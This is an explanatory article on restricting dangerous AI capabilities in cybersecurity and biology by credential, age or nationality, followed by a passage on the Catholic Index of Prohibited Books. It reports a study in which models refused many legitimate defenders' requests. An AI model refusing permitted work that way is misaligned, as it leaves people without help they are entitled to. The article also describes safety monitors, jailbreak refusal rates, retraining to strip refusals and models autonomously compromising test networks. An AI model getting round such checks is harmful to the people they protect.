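# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities by credential or age, and the precedents in restricted knowledge

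## What it means to gate an AI capability

A developer gates an AI capability by making it available only to users who meet a stated condition, such as a verified identity, a profession, an age or a nationality. AI companies apply such gates mainly in cybersecurity and biology, and both companies and legislators set separate limits for minors. Similar restrictions are much older than AI. Churches licensed some people to read forbidden books, and states have long put conditions on who may handle nuclear secrets, strong cryptography or dangerous pathogens.

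### One request, two kinds of user

Someone might ask a chatbot to find vulnerabilities in a program's code, meaning flaws that would let an outsider take control of the program or read its data. The program's maintainer would make this request to fix the flaws, but an intruder could type the same words to exploit them. Specialists call a capability that serves both protective and harmful ends dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this example and announces a scheme for telling maintainers from intruders.

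A developer could refuse all such requests. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often three language models refused requests from defenders. They took 2,390 prompts from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from someone with a legitimate task. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests for the analysis of malicious software, but none of the requests to read through logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

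When students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, the models refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% without such a statement. When the prompt also contained attack vocabulary, they refused 50% of the time. The researchers then removed the statements of authorisation from refused prompts, and refusals on those tasks fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses once will not always refuse again. They suspect that models have learned to treat such statements as a sign of deception, because attackers also claim to be security researchers. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but anyone can still type a claim of authorisation into a chat, and the model cannot check it.

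Serving everyone has the opposite fault, which gets worse as models improve. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to help develop working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The figures are OpenAI's own, and outsiders have confirmed little of them. But if they are even roughly right, anyone who has such output before the maintainers issue a repair could use it to break into other people's machines.

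Developers first tried to avoid these faults with one set of safeguards for all users. They trained models to refuse, added automated classifiers that sort requests and answers by risk, and monitored use. These safeguards mostly judge the request, which in dual-use work often lacks the information needed to judge it. A gate adds information about the person asking, gathered outside the conversation, where someone can verify it.

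### Why the model has to stay on the developer's servers

A developer can treat users differently only if they have to go through the developer to use the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's machines, so users must send requests there through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. Users of an open-weight model instead download the trained parameters, or weights, and run them wherever they like.

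In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explained this difference by arguing that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction with two kinds of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls, for example by retraining a model until it no longer refuses what it was trained to refuse.

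Shevlane argues that sharing only part of the information does not solve the problem, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its makers published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not generate anything unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Information also spreads beyond the people who first receive it, and nobody can take it back.

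Hosting removes these limits. The developer can require a login, set different rules for different users, monitor what they do, cap how often they query the model and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane acknowledged that developers can keep some control over software on the user's own machine, for instance through licence keys that expire, but he called it an uphill struggle, and the developer still cannot see how the software is used.

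### The parts of a gate

Any gate has six parts: the restricted thing, the rule on who may pass, the proof that a user meets the rule, the technical enforcement, the monitoring of use and the sanction for abuse. The gate OpenAI built around GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had all six from its first day. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model to document its abilities and risks, describes the gate.

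OpenAI divided cybersecurity requests by risk. The model assists freely with low-risk dual use, which covers educational and legitimate work that could conceivably help an attacker. Only high-risk dual use is gated, meaning that users need approval. It includes complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by an autonomous agent, and large-scale scanning. OpenAI forbids everyone, including approved users, from using the model for harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or data.

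Any logged-in user had the restricted capabilities by default, and only heavy users had to verify their identity to keep them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals verified their identity online, while companies could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Researchers who wanted still more permissive models could apply to a separate, invitation-only tier.

Enforcement began in training, where OpenAI taught the model to answer high-risk questions as helpfully as it could without giving the high-risk details. OpenAI also used two automated monitors. A fast classifier flagged anything related to cybersecurity and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which placed it in the risk scheme. The system could then send a risky request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

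The same monitors also tracked accounts over time, and they made many mistakes. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were correct catches. For the model's own answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, so these rates do not carry over to it directly, but they do reflect OpenAI's preference for false alarms over misses. OpenAI conceded that false alarms can make real attackers harder to find among the flagged accounts, and said it offered trusted access because the monitors also flagged valuable work.

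Sanctions ranged from a warning to loss of the advanced capabilities, suspension or a ban. Businesses that build on the API could tag each of their users with an identifier, which let OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole application. Enforcement depends on the identity check, because a ban has little effect if the banned person can register again. OpenAI listed failures by its verification vendor and banned users returning under new names among the remaining risks.

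### What each condition stands in for

Developers want to know whether a person will use an answer to do harm. No document can establish that, so every admission rule tests something else that developers hope is correlated with how the person will use the answer.

Verifying users' identities makes it easier to enforce bans and lets investigators find people who misuse a system, but it does not reveal anyone's intentions. Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* notes that confirming who someone is does not establish that they are authorised to take a particular action. This distinction matters in security work, where testers are paid to break into systems, which is usually a crime without the owner's consent. OpenAI's guidance for developers makes the same distinction. Trusted access determines which model a customer may use, but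 the customer remains responsible for keeping the model within the scope of the job.

Training or profession is a proxy for skill, genuine need and having a career to lose. Restricting access on this basis works for people with certificates but excludes capable people without them, quite possibly including the students whose prompts Campbell and colleagues collected. Restricting access to certain organisations leaves much of the vetting to employers, and can also provide a rough measure of how much depends on the systems being defended. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took this route in spring 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at exploiting security flaws for general release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that only about 40 organisations were getting access.

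Nationality is a blunt proxy for allegiance and for the reach of a state's law. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two newly released Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both offline, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, objected that the research he had reviewed on Fable showed no risk beyond those of other publicly available models, some of them Chinese.

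Unlike the other conditions, an age limit usually protects the user more than third parties. Age is a proxy for maturity, which varies a good deal among people born in the same year. Stated purpose is the condition closest to what the developer wants to know, but it is also the easiest to fake. It is useful only when supported by something checkable, such as a contract or later monitoring that shows whether the customer is doing what they described.

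### From staged release to trusted access

The first well-known attempt to hold back a language model restricted access by date and hardly at all by person. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and said the company would withhold the full version for fear of malicious use. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and looked for fake news, impersonation and spam between releases. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in public forums, and admitted that it could not see what skilled state groups were doing. It also let four research organisations study larger versions early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface,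 which was a small precedent for later gates by person.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the academic response to the approach had been largely negative, and that some critics saw no reason to withhold the model. Students at Brown University soon published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Delaying release also fails if the model's files leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

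Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, since anyone who downloaded a released version could use it however they liked. His early example was its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers from 2020. Users needed approval, and OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane also addressed the complaint that this arrangement concentrates power in the developer. He replied that open release lets each user use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. This reply answers the complaint only where such bodies exist and have authority over the developer.

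OpenAI put the idea into practice in cybersecurity. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that the company's models had improved their scores on hacking exercises from 27% in August to 76% in November. It promised tiered access for defenders but warned that neither vetted access nor restricting knowledge would be enough alone. The Decoder reported that OpenAI introduced a limited scheme for certified security experts with its next model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

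Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale, according to Fortune. OpenAI's formal position, however, was that it had no definitive evidence the model could automate serious attacks or the discovery of usable flaws, but could not rule this out and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

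In its launch announcement, OpenAI explained why it sorts users by identity. Earlier restrictions had hindered honest work because some requests were ambiguous, and OpenAI wanted to reduce that friction without helping attackers. It also wanted defenders to have the strongest tools first, because it expected other providers to release many capable models soon, including open-weight ones. If that expectation is right, the gate gives defenders extra time, and its value depends on how quickly they use it.

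OpenAI called the scheme a pilot. Less than ten weeks later, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with additional tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tier. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed replacing case-by-case judgement with automated checks and objective criteria, though OpenAI still chooses the criteria. When it released GPT-6 Cyber later in 2026, with its highest risk rating, it again limited access to a small group of vetted customers.

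## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

Restricting a capability by credential or age makes sense when it is too dangerous to give to everyone but useful enough that some people should have it. Developers and researchers identify such capabilities by grading what a model can do, and they set conditions of access for each grade. Their schemes narrow access as capability rises but leave the exact boundaries open. Even when a capability gets a high grade, restricting it may not prevent much harm, since attackers may have other tools.

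### Fitting the capability to the defender

Differential access, a strategy for cybersecurity dating from 2025, aims to give people who protect computer systems better AI tools than attackers have. It offers developers three approaches:

- *Promote Access* is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly or actively helps defenders adopt it.
- *Manage Access* is for medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities. Users get different permissions depending on who they are.
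- *Deny by Default* is for the highest risks, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the hacking power of a state. Only a few selected defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

Under the strategy, to decide what to restrict, the developer first scores the model on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a professional with three to ten years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer scores each area of cybersecurity separately and uses the highest score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. Safeguards can lower the effective score. Isolating hazardous knowledge in a separate module of the model could also lower it, but this proposal is more experimental.

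The developer then considers each potential recipient's *maturity*, which is its ability to secure and use the capability, and its *criticality*, which is how much depends on it. A maker of a major operating system rates high on both, so it gets access first. Many operators of critical infrastructure are short of security staff, so they need help as well as access. Less depends on any one independent researcher, but researchers find flaws in software that many others use. In a sample scheme, the most trusted companies could automate entire attacks for testing. Researchers could write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, but could not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target.

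Keeping everyone out is risky under this strategy, because hostile states may build or steal an equivalent model while defenders have nothing comparable. If giving even vetted users access is too risky, the developer could keep the model to itself and sell its results, for example by running simulated attacks on a customer's network and reporting the weaknesses.

The strategy does not set the score at which a developer should move from one approach to the next. It uses capability as a stand-in for risk, because estimating risk directly would require knowing what attacks cost, who would attempt them and how well defenders would respond, and little research on these questions exists. It does include one useful test of whether a restriction is needed, which is whether open models already match the new model. If they do, the developer has less reason to restrict it.

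### Sorting whole systems into tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems of every kind into tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development and requires registration, identity checks and monitoring, which tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use, for approved purposes and on controlled servers.

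Four axes determine the tier. Capability comes from the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests and, above all, specific tests for dangerous abilities. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. The remaining axes are the consequences of failure in the system's field, and its declared use together with its safety record. Each axis gives a provisional tier from 1 to 3, and the system gets the highest of them:

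T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

This rule stops a developer from getting a powerful agent into Tier 1 by labelling it educational. It can also be too strict. A system used operationally in financial markets goes in Tier 3 whatever its other scores, so a modest model on a trading desk would need the same vetted access as a frontier system, even if an outsider could do little harm with it.

Toh and Jain also express the limit on access mathematically. X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download. K is the strength of the remaining controls, which falls as access widens. The permitted breadth B is the largest X at which the expected risk R stays within a tolerance R_max:

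B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}

C, A and D stand for capability, autonomy and the consequences of failure. Toh and Jain leave the value of R_max to regulators and give no numerical boundaries between tiers. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, and concede that the scheme needs international cooperation and concentrates capability in fewer hands. The formula also has no term for what legitimate users gain, so two systems with equal risk get equal access even if one is far more useful.

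### Risk thresholds as triggers

Companies use coarser rules. As Toh and Jain note, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that requires stronger security and deployment controls once a model reaches a capability threshold. The company chooses the controls, which might be refusals, gated access or a delayed release.

OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity, which led the company to restrict access to GPT-5.3-Codex, covers models that could automate serious attacks or the discovery of usable flaws. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, describes the next level, "Critical", as the ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that level in September 2026, and OpenAI delayed public access to it while adding controls.

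The Critical rating changed what different users could do with the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it considered higher risk, the company made Astra refuse a wider range of requests. OpenAI later said that users needed separate verification for the cybersecurity functions of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

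Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* attributes a similar distinction to early biosecurity thinking, in which chatbots "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, while specialised biological models "raise the ceiling" for experts.

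The two kinds of risk call for different restrictions. A check on professional standing can keep out novices, who are the concern under CB-1. It is weaker protection against a trained biologist trying to make something new, because that person may hold the credentials it requires.

### Whether biological help makes novices more dangerous

Thresholds measure what a model can do, but the case for restricting access depends on marginal uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a malicious user could do by other means. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly in the largest public randomised trial of language models and novices in dual-use laboratory work. The trial assigned 153 novices either to work with language models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet alone. The primary endpoint was completing a set of laboratory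 tasks, which 5.2% of the group with models did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the finding. But the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better. The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, but it cannot rule out that the models nearly doubled a small chance of success. It also does not show what later models would do.

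It does give a reason to distrust inferences from written tests. Leading models had already outperformed experts on questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but a novice at a bench also needs manual skill and has to know what to ask and when an answer is wrong.

AISI's own experiments suggest greater danger. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. AISI checked the protocols in a laboratory. It also found models more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings are compatible with the trial, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying out every step of it.

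The case for uplift is stronger for computer-based work, where manual skill matters less. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists on some of the tasks involved in assembling a viral DNA sequence. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. Someone making a weapon would also have to complete all the other stages.

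Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that a claim about biological risk needs a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust test of that account. They found the existing research immature. On this evidence, restricting detailed help with planning and troubleshooting is easier to justify than restricting biology in general. The trial provides little evidence that mid-2025 chatbots are a shortcut to finished laboratory work.

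### What simulated networks measure

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attempt a whole attack on cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks with vulnerabilities arranged into a chain of attack. In AISI's range The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that these steps would take a person 20 hours.

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which required no special skill from the person running the model, improved results by up to 59%. A test with a small token budget can therefore put a model in too low a tier.

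In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the entire range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network was small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one.

AISI reported the results from this new range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional research company with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI asked the models to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled password that an intruder can use to gain control) and gave them no hints on how to do it.

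Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI saw these results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of the two models, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

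The test had important limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, which is reasonable for measuring what a gate would have to contain but doesn't show what a member of the public could get. No security team watched the network, one Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. A router error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

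AISI thought the models could do better with improved software around them, a bigger budget or a human guiding them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is strong evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of marginal uplift.

Tests on real software fill part of that gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Finding such flaws is a better sign of uplift than solving an exercise, because an attacker could not look them up.

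Any grade based on these tests goes out of date quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. At that rate, the length could double twice between a developer's annual reviews of its tiers.

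### When a gate beats the alternatives

A simple model can compare a gate with open release and with refusing everyone. Suppose L legitimate users would each gain b from a capability, and M malicious users would each do harm h with it. A share s of that harm would happen anyway, because attackers have other means. The gate rejects a share r of legitimate users and admits a share a of malicious ones. Each check costs c, and everyone applies.

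Refusing everyone is a convenient zero point. Legitimate users gain nothing, and only the unavoidable harm, sMh, occurs. Since this part of the harm is the same under all three policies, it drops out of the comparison. Measured against refusal, the other two policies are worth:

Open release: Lb − M(1−s)h

Gating: L(1−r)b − Ma(1−s)h − c(L+M)

Subtracting the value of open release from that of gating gives the condition under which a gate beats open release:

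M(1−a)(1−s)h > Lrb + c(L+M)

The left side is the harm that the gate actually prevents. The right side is what rejected legitimate users lose, plus the cost of the checks. A gate beats refusing everyone when its own value is above zero:

L(1−r)b > Ma(1−s)h + c(L+M)

Here the benefit to admitted legitimate users has to exceed the extra harm from malicious users who get through, plus the same checking cost.

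The figures in this example are illustrative. If given access, 100,000 legitimate users would gain $1,000 each, and 10 malicious users would do $10 million of harm each. The gate rejects 10% of legitimate users and admits 20% of malicious ones, and each check costs $10. The values below are relative to refusing everyone.

| Share of harm that would happen anyway (s) | Open release | Gating | Better policy |
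|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.50 | $50 million | about $79 million | Gating |
| 0.95 | $95 million | about $88 million | Open release |

The two policies break even near s = 0.86. Beyond that point, attackers have such good alternatives that the gate mostly inconveniences honest users.

The size of the harm matters as much. With s at 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, open release is best if each malicious user would do less than about $2.75 million of harm. Gating is best from there to about $89 million. Above that, the developer should refuse everyone, because the 20% of attackers who get through the gate would do too much damage. These ranges roughly match the three approaches of differential access, but they depend on more than the model's capability.

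A stricter check may lower a but raise r. In the example with s at 0.5, each percentage-point increase in wrongly rejected users costs $1 million, and each percentage-point decrease in wrongly admitted attackers saves $500,000. Tightening the check is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts false acceptance by more than two points for every point it adds to false rejection. At s = 0.95, it would have to cut false acceptance by more than 20 points for every point added.

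Real evidence narrows these quantities only a little. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC found 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. That suggests a high s for ordinary intrusions, although automation could still increase their number. For previously unknown flaws, s is probably lower, at least until comparable open-weight models arrive. Haigh expects them during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. On the benefit side, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Nobody has estimated the value of those repairs, much of which would go to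 people who never used the model.

The model also leaves out some differences among users. The most skilled attackers are probably the most likely to pass a check, so an estimate based on the average false acceptance rate may overstate how much harm the gate prevents. Some rejected defenders will have other tools and lose less than b. The model omits deterrence as well. An identity check may discourage people who would have misused an anonymous account, which makes a gate more valuable, but it may also discourage legitimate users from applying.

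Averages hide very large, rare harms. Suppose open release also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster that no other tool could cause. Its expected cost would be $100 million, as much as the harm from all ten ordinary attackers. If the gate removed 80% of that risk, then even at s = 0.95 gating would be worth about $68 million, while open release would be worth about $5 million less than refusing everyone. For biological weapons, the result can therefore depend mostly on the probability of such a disaster, which neither the laboratory trials nor the threshold tests measure.

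## Forbidden books and licensed readers

OpenAI's trusted access programme began only in 2026, too recently to show how restrictions on access change over many years. From 1559 to 1966, the Catholic Church kept the Roman Index of Prohibited Books, a list of books that Catholics could not read, and licensed selected people to read them anyway. Rabbis, doctors, judges and librarians later found other ways to keep a text from some readers while leaving it open to others.

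### Useful books by banned authors

Several Catholic communities published lists of forbidden books after the Reformation, starting with Paris in 1544. According to the historian Hannah Marcus in *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books* (2020), Pope Paul IV's list of 1559 named nearly 600 authors in three classes. The list banned all works by authors in the first class and only particular books by those in the second. The third class was for anonymous works and works of doubtful authorship. All Protestant authors went into the first class, whatever their subject. Booksellers had to give the local inquisitor a list of their stock, and priests had to refuse absolution to anyone who owned a banned book.

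The Church treated an author's religion as a proxy for the danger of the text, and in medicine this worked poorly. The list included 47 authors who had trained or practised as physicians, and the Church had banned nearly all of them for their religious ties rather than their medicine. Marcus (2015) points out in *Censoring Leonhart Fuchs* that Fuchs, a botanist, had published nothing about religion. Protestants such as Fuchs and the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner had produced many of the best editions of ancient medical texts and the best reference books on medicinal plants, so the ban took away books that Catholic doctors used at work.

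The doctors objected at once. Andrea Pasquale, physician to the Duke of Tuscany, complained that monks had drawn up the list without any physicians or philosophers present. Professors in Bologna were supposed to hand over their books for burning, but they sent Rome lists of the ones they wanted exempted. Within two months of the list's publication, the Vatican had issued further instructions, and officials were looking for alternatives to a complete ban.

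Ten general rules followed in 1564. According to Bridwell Library's *Ten Rules for the Censorship of Texts*, books that were sound apart from isolated heresies had to be corrected, and obscene works were forbidden, though adults could read the classics. Under the fourth rule, in the text published by Fordham University, a bishop or inquisitor could give someone written permission to read a Catholic translation of the Bible in an everyday language if he knew that it would strengthen the person's faith and do no harm. A bookseller who supplied anyone without this permission forfeited the price of the book, which the bishop spent on pious purposes, according to the translation published by CIUHCT, a Portuguese research centre. Rome later tightened the rule with a note in a subsequent edition of the Index. As translated by Source Library, the note denied bishops and inquisitors any new power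 to license vernacular Bibles.

### Applying for a licence

By the early seventeenth century, a reader in Rome applied for a licence to read banned books to the Master of the Sacred Palace, the pope's theologian. Elsewhere in Italy, requests went to the Inquisition or to the Congregation of the Index, a committee of cardinals set up in 1572. Applicants usually named the books they wanted, and many gave their occupation. Bishops could ask for a general licence covering banned books on any subject except religion.

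*Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020) examined nearly 6,000 requests, about 10% of which led to licences for physicians. These doctors argued that their profession was useful to Christian society and that they could not practise it without the banned books. Censors took the idea of usefulness seriously enough to censor the word. In one copy of a medical bibliography, a censor following the Spanish Index of 1612 left the description of Fuchs's work but crossed out the statement that he had written "usefully".

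Occupation was evidence of need, but it was not enough by itself. Licences went largely to powerful people and to professionals in good standing with the Church, according to *Forbidden knowledge* (Martin, 2021), a review of Marcus's book. Connections helped too. In 1558, several months before the Roman list appeared, the pope's physician, Ippolito Salviani, wrote that he was sure of getting a licence for Gessner's book on fish. His friend Ulisse Aldrovandi, a naturalist in Bologna, applied through his Jesuit confessor and named as guarantor his brother, who represented a religious order in Rome. Nobody knows whether that application succeeded, but Aldrovandi got licences later.

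The Church at first insisted on vetting people one at a time. When the University of Bologna asked for a licence covering all its scholars, the Master of the Sacred Palace refused and told the doctors to apply individually for the books most necessary to their profession. Physicians interpreted necessity broadly and asked for histories, philosophy and astrology as well as surgery, partly because medicine at the time included much of this. Girolamo Mercuriale, for example, advised medical students to read Homer and Virgil.

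In *Beyond Sarpi*, McMahon and Marcus (2025) found at least 521 requests over about twenty years to read banned works on the Council of Trent, the sixteenth-century assembly that reformed Catholic doctrine and discipline. The applicants included 61 monks, 60 lawyers, 39 priests, 39 cathedral canons, at least 29 bishops and a painter of still lifes, who also wanted Fuchs's history of plants. Officials approved almost all the bishops' requests and rarely refused anyone a legal commentary on the council. These figures do not show how easily an ordinary Catholic could get a licence, because people with no office or profession to cite may never have applied.

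The same books also show what can happen when a rule covers too much. In 1621 the cardinals responsible for interpreting the council's decrees banned every printed collection of their own rulings, which bishops and lawyers needed for their work. The Congregation of the Index thought that a ban on important texts by so many authors would be hard to enforce, so it licensed everyone who applied to the Master of the Sacred Palace. Licensing then worked more like a register of readers than a test of their fitness, though it could still be strict for other books. Agostinho Barbosa, whose commentary was among the banned works, applied in 1633 for a long list of books that included his own and a hostile history of the council by the Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi, but he did not receive permission to read Sarpi's history.

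### Conditions and evasions

A licence could limit how the reader used the book. In 1622 Federico Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, received lifetime permission to keep banned books in the library he had founded, provided they did not fall into other people's hands. In 1603 the inquisitor of Bologna wrote permission in Aldrovandi's copy of one encyclopedia for him to read it at a particular villa. Mercuriale needed a licence to take his library with him when he moved from Bologna to Pisa in 1595.

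The most laborious condition of a licence was expurgation, which meant deleting the offending passages and keeping the rest. It became a standard condition after the Church published an official list of deletions in 1607, according to *Review of Forbidden knowledge* (Davies, 2021). Readers made the deletions themselves. Some cut passages out or covered them with thick ink, while others drew a thin line that left the words legible or inserted blank slips of paper. Readers could have the commentaries on the Council of Trent uncut, so for those books the Church controlled only who read them.

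The Church did not have the experts to compile the deletions, so it asked professors at Padua, then Europe's leading centre of medical learning. The people best able to judge which passages mattered also wanted to keep the books whole. Owners would not lend their books, and few scholars finished the tedious work. Girolamo Rossi, a physician in Ravenna, corrected more than a dozen works, but many of his corrections never reached the printed list.

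Many readers avoided the system. Italian doctors smuggled books and got new ones through friendships with Protestant colleagues. Venetian booksellers hid stock under their benches. One book owner in Padua told the authorities that he had found a banned work where he went to urinate and had not known it was banned. Handwritten copies of the Trent rulings circulated for decades, and readers began asking permission for them only after the printed versions were banned.

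Local rulers weakened enforcement further. Venice's government announced that the Inquisition would have to buy any books it wanted to burn, and Duke Cosimo de' Medici of Florence proposed a fire for show that would spare poor booksellers. In 1565 the cardinal of Bologna remarked that the Index had had little effect in his city. But part of Aldrovandi's library had been burned in 1559. Marcus thinks Aldrovandi's earlier trouble with the Inquisition and his new university post may have forced him to obey rules that other scholars largely ignored.

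Marcus argues that asking whether this censorship was effective misses much of what it did. The Church suppressed some texts but also created an approved readership for others, in which doctors and clergy debated the books' uses. This raised the standing of university-trained physicians above other healers, because the Church had accepted them as experts. Times Higher Education's *Forbidden Knowledge, by Hannah Marcus*, calls the system of licences and corrections "leaky" but also says it strengthened the profession. Readers who had no Latin benefited less. Marcus cites the historian Gigliola Fragnito's finding that the ban on devotional works in everyday Italian split readers into an educated elite and everyone else.

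The Church published 32 editions of the Roman Index, the last in 1948, according to History of Information's *The Sacred Congregation of the Inquisition Begins Publication of the Index Librorum*.

### A minimum age for mysticism

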